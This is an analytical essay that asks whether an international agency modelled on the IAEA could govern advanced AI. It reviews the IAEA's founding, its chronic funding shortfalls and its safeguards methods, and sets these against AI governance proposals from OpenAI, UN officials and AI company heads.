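# Could an IAEA for AI Deliver? The Track Records of International Technology Bodies

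## What an international AI agency is supposed to do, and how to judge delivery

An "IAEA for AI" is a proposed international agency that would oversee the most capable AI systems, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) oversees civilian nuclear material. Company heads, UN officials and academics have been asking for one since 2023, but they have used the name for very different institutions, including inspectorates that could hold back a product launch, panels of scientists and shared laboratories. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and watches for violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. Other treaty bodies deal with chemical weapons, the ozone layer and the climate, and their records are the closest thing to evidence about what a new agency could achieve.

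### Who has asked for one

The debate took off in the spring of 2023. Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?* traces it to an April article in *Wired* in which the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury called for global oversight. The version most people now have in mind came a month later, when OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems.

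Their agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a model, and regulate how they secured it. It would have authority over systems above a threshold of capability or of compute, the processing capacity used to train or run a model. Systems well below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what a chatbot may say, to individual countries. OpenAI suggested working towards the agency in stages, with companies first adopting parts of the regime voluntarily and individual countries then putting it into effect.

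António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters in June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA, TRT World reported. He cautioned that "only member states can create it", a point advocates often omit. His concerns were broader than OpenAI's. The advisory body he announced at the same time was to consider human rights, the rule of law and the common good, and was not limited to catastrophic risk. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, also supported an AI watchdog and wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation.

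Guterres has since changed his wording. In September 2026 he spoke of guardrails, coordination between the leading AI countries and perhaps a summit, according to an Associated Press report in La Nación, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*. That November he asked member states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible supervision, according to Știrile ProTV's *Secretarul ONU*. He did not specify who would provide that supervision.

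Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general, also made the nuclear comparison. She told the news agency AFP in September 2026 that governments should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. In Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian version of the AFP report, she argues that the United States and China must agree on the technology's future. She was comparing dangers more than designing an institution, and she trailed well behind in the Security Council's tenth straw poll, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. Her rival Olara Otunnu of Uganda did propose a special body, but TASS's *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special body on AI* describes one that would oversee the UN's own work on AI, a much narrower task than inspecting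 companies such as OpenAI.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general and another candidate for UN secretary-general, doubts that the agency's model would work for AI, because so many scattered developers build AI systems. Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race* quotes him asking for a "collaborative platform" instead. Some advocates now ask for the functions of an international agency without asking for the agency itself. On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the Security Council for common standards for testing models, stronger verification, international reporting of serious incidents and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The United States opposed any global regulatory body at the same meeting, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported.

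### Six jobs under one name

Separating the jobs that an international AI agency might do clears up much of the confusion. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that such a body might perform and groups them into four model institutions, each with precedents. Several of its authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, two of the companies that the body would oversee. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) adds emergency response, which the IAEA handles through its Incident and Emergency Centre. The table combines the two accounts.

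| Function | What it would mean for AI | Body usually cited |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Experts agree on what is known about capabilities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Standard-setting | Common rules for developing, testing and securing models | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO); Financial Action Task Force, which writes rules against money laundering |
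| Inspection | Outsiders check that developers and states keep to the rules | IAEA; Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
| Incident response | Fast warning and help when something goes wrong | IAEA's emergency centre |
| Sharing of benefits | Access to advanced systems for poorer countries | Gavi, which finances vaccines; the Global Fund, which finances treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria |
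| Joint research | Governments pool money and scientists in one project | CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva; ITER, the fusion project in France |

The IAEA does several of these jobs, which helps explain why people with different aims cite it. Besides inspecting, it sets safety standards and helps countries with radiotherapy and crop breeding. But academic authors cite it mostly for its policing role. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found that nuclear models were most prominent in proposals on safety standards, compliance monitoring and verification. Several of the proposals it covered combined features of the IAEA, the IPCC, CERN and ICAO.

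These jobs require very different sacrifices from governments. A scientific panel needs experts, a budget and some protection from politics, and it can publish a useful report even about a country that refuses to cooperate. An inspectorate needs the right to enter buildings and examine records that companies regard as trade secrets and states may regard as military secrets. Ho and colleagues found that in 2023 international bodies were already working on consensus and, to a small extent, on standards, but were doing little oversight or certification. The only input controls they could cite were American, Japanese and Dutch export restrictions on chips and chip-making machines, which are national measures aimed at China.

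Joint research does not always require inspections. Ho and colleagues imagined a safety project that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, has described a more ambitious version called the "island", in which a single secure international laboratory would do all research on superintelligence and governments would prohibit it everywhere else. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported something similar under the name "CERN for AI", although CERN has never had to stop others from doing particle physics. Wasil points out that a prohibition like Hogarth's depends on finding unauthorised projects, so it would require inspections.

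### From declaration to working agency

International bodies usually begin with a political declaration that is not legally binding, such as a speech, a summit communiqué or a resolution. The IAEA was founded in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" initiative. The UN General Assembly had already created an Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, in its first resolution. Backovsky and Bryson recount that the commission failed when the Soviet Union vetoed the American plan for international limits on nuclear weapons and technology.

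Diplomats negotiate a treaty to turn a declaration into obligations. A state that signs the treaty signals that it intends to join, but only ratification commits it. In many countries ratification requires a vote in parliament, so governments sometimes sign and never ratify. A treaty usually enters into force after a set number of states have ratified it. Some treaties also require ratification by specific states, so a single holdout can prevent the treaty from taking effect. Once in force, the treaty binds only the states that have ratified it, and it normally applies to AI developers through those states' national laws.

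The members of a treaty body typically meet in a conference, often once a year. Between conferences, a smaller governing board of states makes many of the decisions, while the secretariat, the body's permanent staff, does the daily work under a director general. How much the staff may do without asking the board varies and can matter a great deal. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series*, Grossi described how he arranged a permanent IAEA presence at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in 2022, after Russian troops had seized it. He said that if he had asked the board for a special session, he would be "still waiting for an approval". Grossi was campaigning to be UN secretary-general and had reason to praise energetic leadership, but Backovsky and Bryson reach a similar view from outside. They attribute much of the IAEA's effectiveness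 to a secretariat insulated enough from politics to contradict even the United States, as its director general did over Iraq in 2003.

An international agency also needs funding. An assessed contribution is the membership fee that a state is legally obliged to pay, generally in proportion to the size of its economy. A voluntary contribution is money that a state gives on top of that fee, often for a purpose it chooses. The IAEA calls this extrabudgetary funding. Voluntary money lets a body grow beyond what its most reluctant member would accept, but the body then has to follow the donors' interests and loses the money when those interests change. Assessed contributions aren't entirely safe either, because a large member can withhold them despite its legal obligation and leave the body unable to pay salaries. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline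 nears* describes a UN hit hard by the Trump administration's funding cuts.

### Checking and reporting

Proposals for AI often conflate transparency reporting with verification. In transparency reporting, a state or company publishes its own account of what it has done, while verification requires someone else to check whether a commitment is being kept. A developer that publishes the results of its safety tests is doing transparency reporting, however long and candid the document. The document becomes part of verification when an outsider repeats the tests or compares the account with records that the developer did not select.

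Nuclear inspection also starts from a self-description, in which the state declares what material it has and where. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material, and the value of the system lies in these checks. Reporting alone still gives critics a statement to hold the author to and can expose gaps between companies' practices, but it cannot reveal what the author left out.

Many cases fall in between. A company may hire its own auditor, or a committee of governments may review national reports without the right to make site visits. It helps to ask who picked the checker, what the checker may see, and whether the findings are published even if the checked party dislikes them. OpenAI's suggested first stage, in which companies voluntarily adopt some of the agency's requirements, could be classed either way depending on those details.

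### Five questions and two difficulties

Five questions are enough to start telling an agency that delivers from one that exists mainly on paper: what did its founders declare, what did anyone pay for, what did its members bind themselves to, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach?

An agency's work is judged against its declared aim, so a vague aim does lasting damage. The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly democratic governments launched in 2020, is an example. Backovsky and Bryson, who was one of the partnership's experts, report that outsiders at the UN thought its main purpose was governance, but that its terms of reference, at the Trump administration's insistence, ruled out developing "high-level AI norms or policy". They say that for at least three years its steering committee took this to mean that its experts could not study AI governance at all. Grossi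 likewise says that organisations with a well-defined objective and a clear service to provide, such as civil aviation rules, "tend to work very, very well".

An agency's funding shows how committed its members are. Its budget has to be judged by whether it is large enough for the task and by where the money comes from, because a programme that relies on two or three donors lasts only as long as they are willing to fund it. Members' commitments have to be judged by whether the text says "shall", which is binding, or "should", which is not, as well as by the terms for withdrawal and which countries have not joined. An agreement on advanced AI without the United States or China would miss much of what it was meant to govern.

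The IAEA comparison is most often misleading about the consequences of breaking the rules. OpenAI's proposed agency would itself restrict deployment, but the IAEA has no comparable power to punish. As Wasil explains, it inspects, evaluates the evidence, reports, and can refer a country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. After the OPCW found Syria in violation of the chemical weapons ban, its members suspended some of Syria's privileges, but the Security Council, where Russia had sided with Syria, blocked stricter measures. OpenAI was therefore asking for an agency stronger than the IAEA, since an exact copy would leave the hardest decisions to the great powers.

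Even good answers to all five questions do not settle whether a body made a difference, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Backovsky and Bryson call the IAEA and the wider non-proliferation regime one of the most successful cases of governing a new technology, but they also report the arguments of critics who give more of the credit to American efforts to contain the spread of nuclear technology. The small number of nuclear-armed states is consistent with both explanations. High compliance is weaker evidence than it seems, because governments readily join treaties that require what they already planned to do. Better evidence comes from episodes in which an inspector's finding changed what a government did, or from comparing similar problems under different institutions. Chemical and biological weapons allow such a comparison, because only the chemical ban has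 an inspectorate.

The other difficulty is that a body can perform all its duties, from publishing reports to carrying out inspections, while the problem grows. This is a serious prospect for AI. Ho and colleagues warned that a standard-setting organisation would struggle to keep up with the pace of development. Evaluators should therefore judge procedure and outcome separately, and trace a bad outcome to whoever had the power to prevent it. When Iran's secret nuclear work came to light in the early 2000s, the IAEA investigated and reported the country to the Security Council. Sanctions and negotiations led to a deal with extensive inspections, which took effect in 2016. The United States withdrew from the deal two years later, a decision in which the inspectors had no say.

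## The IAEA's founding promises, its programmes and its money

The speech that led to the IAEA's creation said little about inspection, now the agency's best-known job. On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to a new international agency. The agency would guard this pool and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and power generation, especially in countries short of electricity. Eisenhower expected arsenals to shrink as the pool grew. He said an advantage of the plan was that it could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of trying to agree on worldwide inspection, which the UN's Atomic Energy Commission had failed to do.

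Governments approved the agency's Statute in October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957. Its two aims for the IAEA were to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody used the agency's help for military purposes. The Statute kept the pool of fissile material but made contributions optional. Under Article IX, members "may" supply whatever quantities they think advisable. Joining did not oblige a state to open its own nuclear plants to inspectors. The agency could check the projects it assisted, but it could check anything else only if the state separately agreed.

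The penalties in the Statute were also designed for the original plan. Besides referring a state to the Security Council, the board can demand that it remedy the violation, cut off assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment supplied. These measures would worry a country that depended on the agency for its reactor fuel, but hardly any country ever has.

### What became of the uranium pool

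The United States offered the new agency 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the fissile form of uranium. The Soviet Union offered 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. Very little of this was ever delivered. Supplier countries preferred bilateral agreements with their customers, which brought them business and political influence, and uranium turned out to be less scarce than governments had feared. The IAEA did arrange some small transfers, such as three tonnes of Canadian natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor in 1959, but it acted more as a broker than a bank, and the American and Soviet arsenals kept growing.

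The promotional work started much faster. Within its first few years, the agency was sending experts and equipment to poorer members, which it now calls technical cooperation. It published its first safety standard, on handling radioactive isotopes, in 1958. The agency's safety standards bind the IAEA itself and the projects it assists. Otherwise, each government decides whether to write them into national law.

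The IAEA's inspection role grew slowly. In 1961 its board adopted the first rules for safeguards, the agency's system for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, but they covered only small reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a separate treaty that entered into force in March 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to conclude comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA, covering all their nuclear material. Finland's was the first under the NPT, entering into force in February 1972, fourteen and a half years after the IAEA's Statute did. Safeguards became the agency's largest programme only in the late 1970s, according to Mayhew and Kirsten's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, a 2023 guide from a Vienna think tank. An AI agency founded on the same model could exist for years before it had much to inspect.

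### Two treaties in five months

Governments can move much faster after a disaster. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Experts drafted two conventions in Vienna that summer, and a special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted both on 26 September, five months after the accident. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident entered into force in October 1986 and the assistance convention the following February.

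The notification convention covers accidents that release radioactive material, or probably will, if the release could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The state where the accident happens must immediately tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then give them the information they need to limit the harm. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but are not required to.

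Under the assistance convention, a country in trouble may ask any other member, or the IAEA, for help. A country that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. The convention also settles practical matters that could delay a rescue team, such as who directs it, who pays and what legal immunity its members have.

Neither convention gives inspectors a right of entry or penalises a state for failing to report, and the state where the accident happens first judges whether the duty applies. These limited demands probably help explain why the conventions were agreed so quickly. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how states should run their reactors, followed only in 1994 and relies on governments reviewing one another's national reports. The incident reporting that Amodei requested from the Security Council in 2026 resembles the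 1986 notification duty, and it may be among the quickest of the proposed functions of an AI agency to negotiate. It would still need a definition of a serious incident. An accident inside an AI company may also leave no outside trace like the radioactive fallout that alerted the Swedes.

### A fuel bank, sixty-six years later

Something like Eisenhower's pool now exists on a small scale at a metals plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA owns a reserve there of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel for power reactors, which is unsuitable for bombs without further enrichment. The reserve is meant to give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants, which can also produce weapons material.

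A handful of donors paid for the uranium bank. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that governments provided another $100 million. The United States gave about $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, the building opened in August 2017, and the uranium arrived between October and December 2019.

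A country can buy from the bank only if political events have cut off its commercial supply, it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and it pays the market price. The stock would run one large reactor for about three years, and the world has more than 400 reactors. None of the stock came from the superpowers' weapons stockpiles, so it contributes nothing to the disarmament half of Eisenhower's plan. The bank may still be worth having as insurance, which could benefit a country that never draws on it. But the project needed a private gift to start and took thirteen years to finish.

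### What the members pay for

Members negotiate the budget that funds the agency's ordinary work every two years. The figures for 2026 come from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025).

| Part of the plan for 2026 | € million | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget, operations | 436.1 | Assessed contributions |
| Regular budget, buildings and equipment | 6.0 | Assessed contributions |
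| Technical cooperation | 129.1 | Mostly voluntary payments towards agreed targets |
| Activities listed as "unfunded" | 187.6 | Donors the agency still has to find |
| Total, after rounding | 758.9 | |

The regular budget of €442.1 million is 58 per cent of the €759 million that the agency planned to use. Almost a quarter of the total was unfunded when the plan appeared, so anyone who quotes €759 million as the IAEA's budget is including money the agency only hoped to receive.

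Nuclear verification, which covers the inspectors and their laboratories, gets €171.4 million, or 39 per cent of the operating budget. Its share has barely changed since 2014, when it was 38 per cent of a €341.7 million operating budget, according to figures Mayhew and Kirsten collected. Management and administration take 22 per cent. Nuclear power, nuclear applications such as medicine and farming, and safety and security get 10 or 11 per cent each, and the remaining 7 per cent pays for managing technical cooperation.

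Mayhew and Kirsten write that the balance between promotion and policing is usually the hardest part of the negotiations. Many developing countries joined for the radiotherapy and crop science and do not want to pay for inspections elsewhere. In 1971 the members agreed to spare poorer countries part of the cost of safeguards and charge richer ones more. They have been phasing out this relief since 2006, with up to 25 years allowed for the least developed countries. In February 2026 the G77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, continued the argument by insisting that savings should not come from technical cooperation.

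Technical cooperation has its own funding system. Members agree on a funding target, and each receives a suggested share that it has no legal duty to pay. Since 1997 the secretariat has considered a country's payment record when it allocates projects and buys equipment. This gives recipients a reason to contribute but puts little pressure on a rich donor that receives no projects.

### A budget that inflation shrinks

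Members have resisted growth in the regular budget since the 1980s. For most of that time their rule was zero real growth, which lets the budget rise only with prices. Zero nominal growth is harsher, because the budget stays fixed in euros while inflation reduces what it can buy. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 2026 Korea Times column by John Carlson and John Tilemann, traces both policies to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of the main Western contributors to UN bodies. Tilemann was chief of staff to two IAEA directors general, so he is hardly neutral, but the budget papers support his account of the general trend.

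In 2023 the agency needed 11.6 per cent more than the year before to keep up with inflation, but members approved 6.6 per cent. Grossi still kept the next budgets at zero real growth, the standard he set out in the IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025*. He proposed the same for 2026 and 2027, but members chose zero nominal growth, which cut €51 million from his proposal over the two years. The secretariat had found €4.4 million in efficiencies over the same period, less than a tenth of the gap. Staff costs make up 74 per cent of the operating budget, which leaves little else to cut.

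Meanwhile, the agency's work is growing. Twenty countries joined in the decade before the 2026–2027 budget, bringing the membership to 180, and the agency was applying safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material. In May 2026, the EU (2026) described the consecutive frozen budgets as real cuts that the agency could not sustain without harming its programmes. The EU and its members still supported the frozen budget for 2027, "in the spirit of consensus".

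Voluntary money fills some of the gap. States that insist on a small regular budget often pay extra for the programmes they like. Members have protected inspections from donors' influence. Mayhew and Kirsten explain that inspections must be paid for from the regular budget, while donors may fund related work such as research and training. Nuclear security, which means guarding material against theft and sabotage, has no such protection. The agency created a voluntary fund for it in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, and members have never agreed to replace this with predictable fees. The IAEA's accounts for 2024 show that voluntary cash contributions fell by €31.9 million, or 11.4 per cent, while the cost of staff in donor-funded posts rose.

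An AI inspectorate would do well to copy the IAEA's rule of funding inspections from assessed contributions. If it relied on donations, the obvious donors would be companies and governments with a stake in the results, and an inspectorate should not depend on the goodwill of those it inspects. The drawback is that inspectors can run short of money when large members pay late.

### The right to pay late

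Members must pay their contributions within 30 days of the agency's request. A member that has not paid by the following 1 January is a year in arrears. The only sanction, under Article XIX of the Statute, is that a state owing two full years of contributions can lose its vote. A government can therefore stay about a year behind indefinitely and keep all its rights.

The rule does seem to deter permanent default, as Carlson and Tilemann concede, but it does much less for the agency's cash flow. The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the annual budget, roughly $250 million, and according to the column both are paying late more and more often. The United States has long tended to pay UN bodies towards the end of the calendar year, which helps explain why the agency runs short in late summer and autumn.

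The IAEA nearly ran out of money in 2023. That September, Grossi told the board that members owed more than €200 million and that in a month he would be unable to pay salaries "or for the lights", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. Forty-four per cent of members, including major donors, were in arrears. He thanked the American ambassador for letting the agency use some money "in a creative way" to get through September, and said the only comparable episode had been in 1995. Members paid up, and the agency's cash position was sound throughout 2024.

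In November 2025 Grossi again reported a serious cash shortage caused by late payments, according to an EU (2025) statement, which noted that every EU country had paid in full. By May 2026, members still owed €124.2 million to the regular budget, nearly a third of the sum due for 2025. An EU (2026) statement called the increase unprecedented. Members had owed €81.2 million at the end of 2021. The agency was not wasting its money. The auditor approved its accounts, and it had spent 99.8 per cent of its regular budget.

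In June 2026, Grossi told the board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid that year's contributions, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The UN's separate headquarters budget also faced a mid-August limit, according to the UN's *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time*.

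The IAEA got through mid-August without shutting down. Carlson and Tilemann still described an "ongoing financial crisis" on 9 September, and Grossi opened the annual General Conference in Vienna five days later (Global Issues, *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification*, 2026). It is unclear how much of the rescue came from late payments and how much from postponed spending. This matters because outsiders may not notice for some time if an agency stays open by delaying training, equipment or visits. Doubts about American funding remained on 20 October, when Stricker's *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026) discussed the pressure on two leading non-proliferation bodies.

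To remedy this, the secretariat has proposed a larger reserve, equal to one-twelfth of the annual regular budget, or about €37 million. That is less than a third of what members owed in May 2026. EU governments support the proposal, and members are due to discuss the details in 2027.

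## How IAEA inspectors check a country's declarations

IAEA inspectors can check only what a country has agreed to, and these agreements vary widely. Japan must account for all its nuclear material, while the United States decides which of its civilian plants the agency may choose to inspect and keeps its weapons plants off limits. These differences explain much of what the agency can and cannot report each year.

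### What countries have agreed to

Article III of the NPT requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, and the treaties that set up nuclear-weapon-free zones and the treaty banning nuclear weapons contain similar requirements, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. A state that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons must also bring a comprehensive safeguards agreement into force before inspectors can enter under the treaty. At the end of 2025, 182 states had done so and three NPT members had not. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that two of the three, Guinea and Somalia, brought their agreements into force in 2026.

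A state that breaks its safeguards agreement also breaks Article III of the NPT. For this reason, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* calls it misleading to say, as people sometimes do, that the IAEA has no mandate to check whether states comply with the treaty itself.

For decades, inspectors working under comprehensive agreements mostly checked what states declared. After Iraq's hidden programme came to light in 1991, the board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts it must also tell the agency about its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its fuel-cycle research and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already inspecting the site. The protocol is voluntary, and at the end of 2025 it was in force in 138 of the 182 states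 with comprehensive agreements, but not in Brazil, which enriches uranium.

States with little or no nuclear material can avoid most of the paperwork by adding a small quantities protocol to their comprehensive agreement. The original 1974 text suspended both the state's duty to send the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material and the agency's right to inspect, so the IAEA had to rely on the state's claim that it had almost none. The board recognised this as a weakness in 2005 and approved a stricter text, but each state had to accept the change. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol only in 2024, according to the IAEA.

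The IAEA barely inspects the strongest nuclear states. The NPT recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) and does not require them to accept any safeguards. Each has a voluntary offer agreement, under which it lists civilian facilities and the agency selects a few to inspect. The state can later withdraw material from inspection. The offers were partly a concession to countries such as West Germany and Japan, which complained that inspections would burden only their industries.

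India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and their agreements cover only particular facilities and materials. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009. Therefore, no nuclear-armed state has to open its whole nuclear programme to the IAEA. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (1990) suggested that the most challenging development ahead might be full safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material in the nuclear-weapon states. That has still not happened. An AI agency with the same exemption would leave out the United States and China, the two countries it would most need to inspect.

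### From the declaration to the inventory

In a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a national authority first reports to the IAEA what nuclear material each plant holds, then sends updates when material enters, leaves or changes form. It also gives the agency the design of each plant. Inspectors compare the design with the building, sometimes during construction, because hidden pipework is much easier to spot before the concrete is poured. They have been doing this at an underground repository for spent fuel in Finland, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

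About once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory, listing everything in the plant. Inspectors then check the list against the plant's records and the material itself. They rarely have time to measure every item, so they measure a random sample. The sample size depends on how much missing material they want to be able to detect. The IAEA usually uses a significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out. *Unsafeguardable Enriching Uranium and Reprocessing Spent Fuel* puts this at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

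Suppose a store contains 200 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium. Someone who wanted 8 kg could empty four of them. If inspectors measured 32 cans at random, they would have about an even chance of finding at least one empty can. For a 90 per cent chance, they would need to measure 87. The thief could instead take 40 grams from every can, which a quick radiation check might miss. Inspectors therefore combine quick tests on many items with precise measurements of a few.

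For quick tests, inspectors use radiation detectors, which can identify material inside a closed container. Spent reactor fuel stored under water gives off a faint blue glow, and the IAEA has approved a partly autonomous robot that floats on the pool and records the glow. For precise measurements, inspectors take small samples and send them to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, or to another laboratory in its network. A joint laboratory at Rokkasho, Japan, analyzes samples from the large reprocessing plant there, so that they do not have to be sent elsewhere.

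### Seals, swabs and satellites

An inventory can go out of date as soon as the inspectors leave. The agency seals containers and points cameras at places where material could move, so that inspectors don't have to measure everything again on the next visit. Together, the seals, cameras and visits maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is. In 2025 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

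Inspectors had to send many older seals to headquarters to be checked for tampering, but they can check the newer ones on the spot. At a few storage sites, a laser curtain now detects anyone entering the area, so inspectors don't have to seal every cask separately. The IAEA reported that its cameras, electronic seals and monitoring systems were available more than 99.9 per cent of the time. That figure reflects equipment failures and does not measure how often a government kept inspectors away. Remote equipment has been particularly useful in Ukraine, where the war has restricted access.

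Seals and cameras protect material that the agency already knows about. To look for anything else, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth swabs. Processing uranium or plutonium leaves tiny particles that are difficult to clean away, and a laboratory can measure how highly enriched a uranium particle is. If a plant has declared only low-enriched uranium, a highly enriched particle needs an explanation. There may be an innocent one, such as second-hand equipment that carried the particle in. Laboratories are also developing ways to determine the age of particles.

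Analysts in Vienna also study satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and news reports. The agency bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025. An image can show a new building or unusual traffic but not what is happening indoors, so it is most useful where the agency has a right to visit and ask questions. The Additional Protocol makes such visits and questions much easier.

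### Judging the country as a whole

A group of IAEA specialists assembles the evidence on each state. The agency has recently standardised how it plans inspections for states with a broader conclusion, the finding that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The specialists identify every plausible route by which such a state could get enough material for one bomb, whether by diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. They estimate how long each route would take, treating up to two years as near term and five years or more as long term. They give the most attention to short routes and those involving sensitive material, such as separated plutonium. They then decide what inspectors should do and how often.

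By mid-2025 the agency had applied this method to 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell. That helps an inspectorate with a frozen budget, but it makes the result depend more on analysts' estimates of what a state could secretly build. Russia and several other members objected in the 2010s that judging countries individually could allow politics to influence the process. The IAEA responds that it applies the same technical standards to every country.

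The director general reports the results to the board each year. The full report is for governments, but the board decides whether to release a short Safeguards Statement with some background, as in the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019). In June 2026, Australia asked for the 2025 statement to be released, according to *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. The public can therefore see what the IAEA concluded about groups of states, but usually not the measurements behind those conclusions.

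### When the error is bigger than a bomb

Counting works well at most reactors, because their fuel comes in numbered assemblies. Plants that handle nuclear material as liquid, powder or gas are much more difficult. They include enrichment plants, fuel factories and reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel to extract plutonium. For each accounting period, inspectors look at the "material unaccounted for":

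Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A reprocessing plant might start the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receive 8,000 kg in spent fuel, ship 7,900 kg and end the year with 390 kg. The formula gives 300 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 390, or 10 kg unaccounted for, which is more than a significant quantity. But if the plant can measure its annual flow only to within 1 per cent, the balance has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The 10 kg could have gone to a weapons programme, or it could be a measurement error.

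The agency has to decide how large an apparent loss should raise an alarm. If the threshold were 8 kg, a plant of this kind that had lost nothing would still trigger an alarm in about 46 per cent of years, assuming the 80 kg is one standard deviation of a normal distribution. Keeping false alarms to 5 per cent of years would require a threshold of about 132 kg. A real loss would then have to reach about 263 kg, enough for 33 bombs by the agency's measure, for the accounts to have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it.

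Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised this problem in 1990 in *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?*, written for the Nuclear Control Institute. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls his paper "seminal" and emphasises the technical and political obstacles he described. J. E. Lovett defended the opposite view in "International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective", part of a symposium published by the American Physical Society (APS, 1990).

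One way the IAEA deals with this is to draw up the balance more often. If the plant in the example did this monthly, each balance would cover about 667 kg, and a 1 per cent error would be only 6.7 kg. Monthly balances also fit the agency's goal of detecting a diversion of separated plutonium within a month. With the same 5 per cent rate of false alarms, the accounts would have about a one in three chance of showing that someone took 8 kg in a single month. If the plant drew up weekly balances over 50 working weeks, each would cover 160 kg with an error of 1.6 kg, so a sudden loss of 8 kg would stand out.

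Slow theft remains difficult to detect. Someone who took 8 kg over those 50 weeks would remove only 160 grams a week. Adding up the weekly results would help if the errors were random. They would partly cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of about 11 kg for the year. But a badly calibrated instrument produces the same error every week, and in the worst case the uncertainty goes back to 80 kg.

Frequent balances also require estimating how much plutonium is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running, because a full clean-out stops production and operators avoid doing it often. The IAEA Bulletin article noted that automation and remote handling, which protect workers from radiation, could also make the material less accessible to inspectors.

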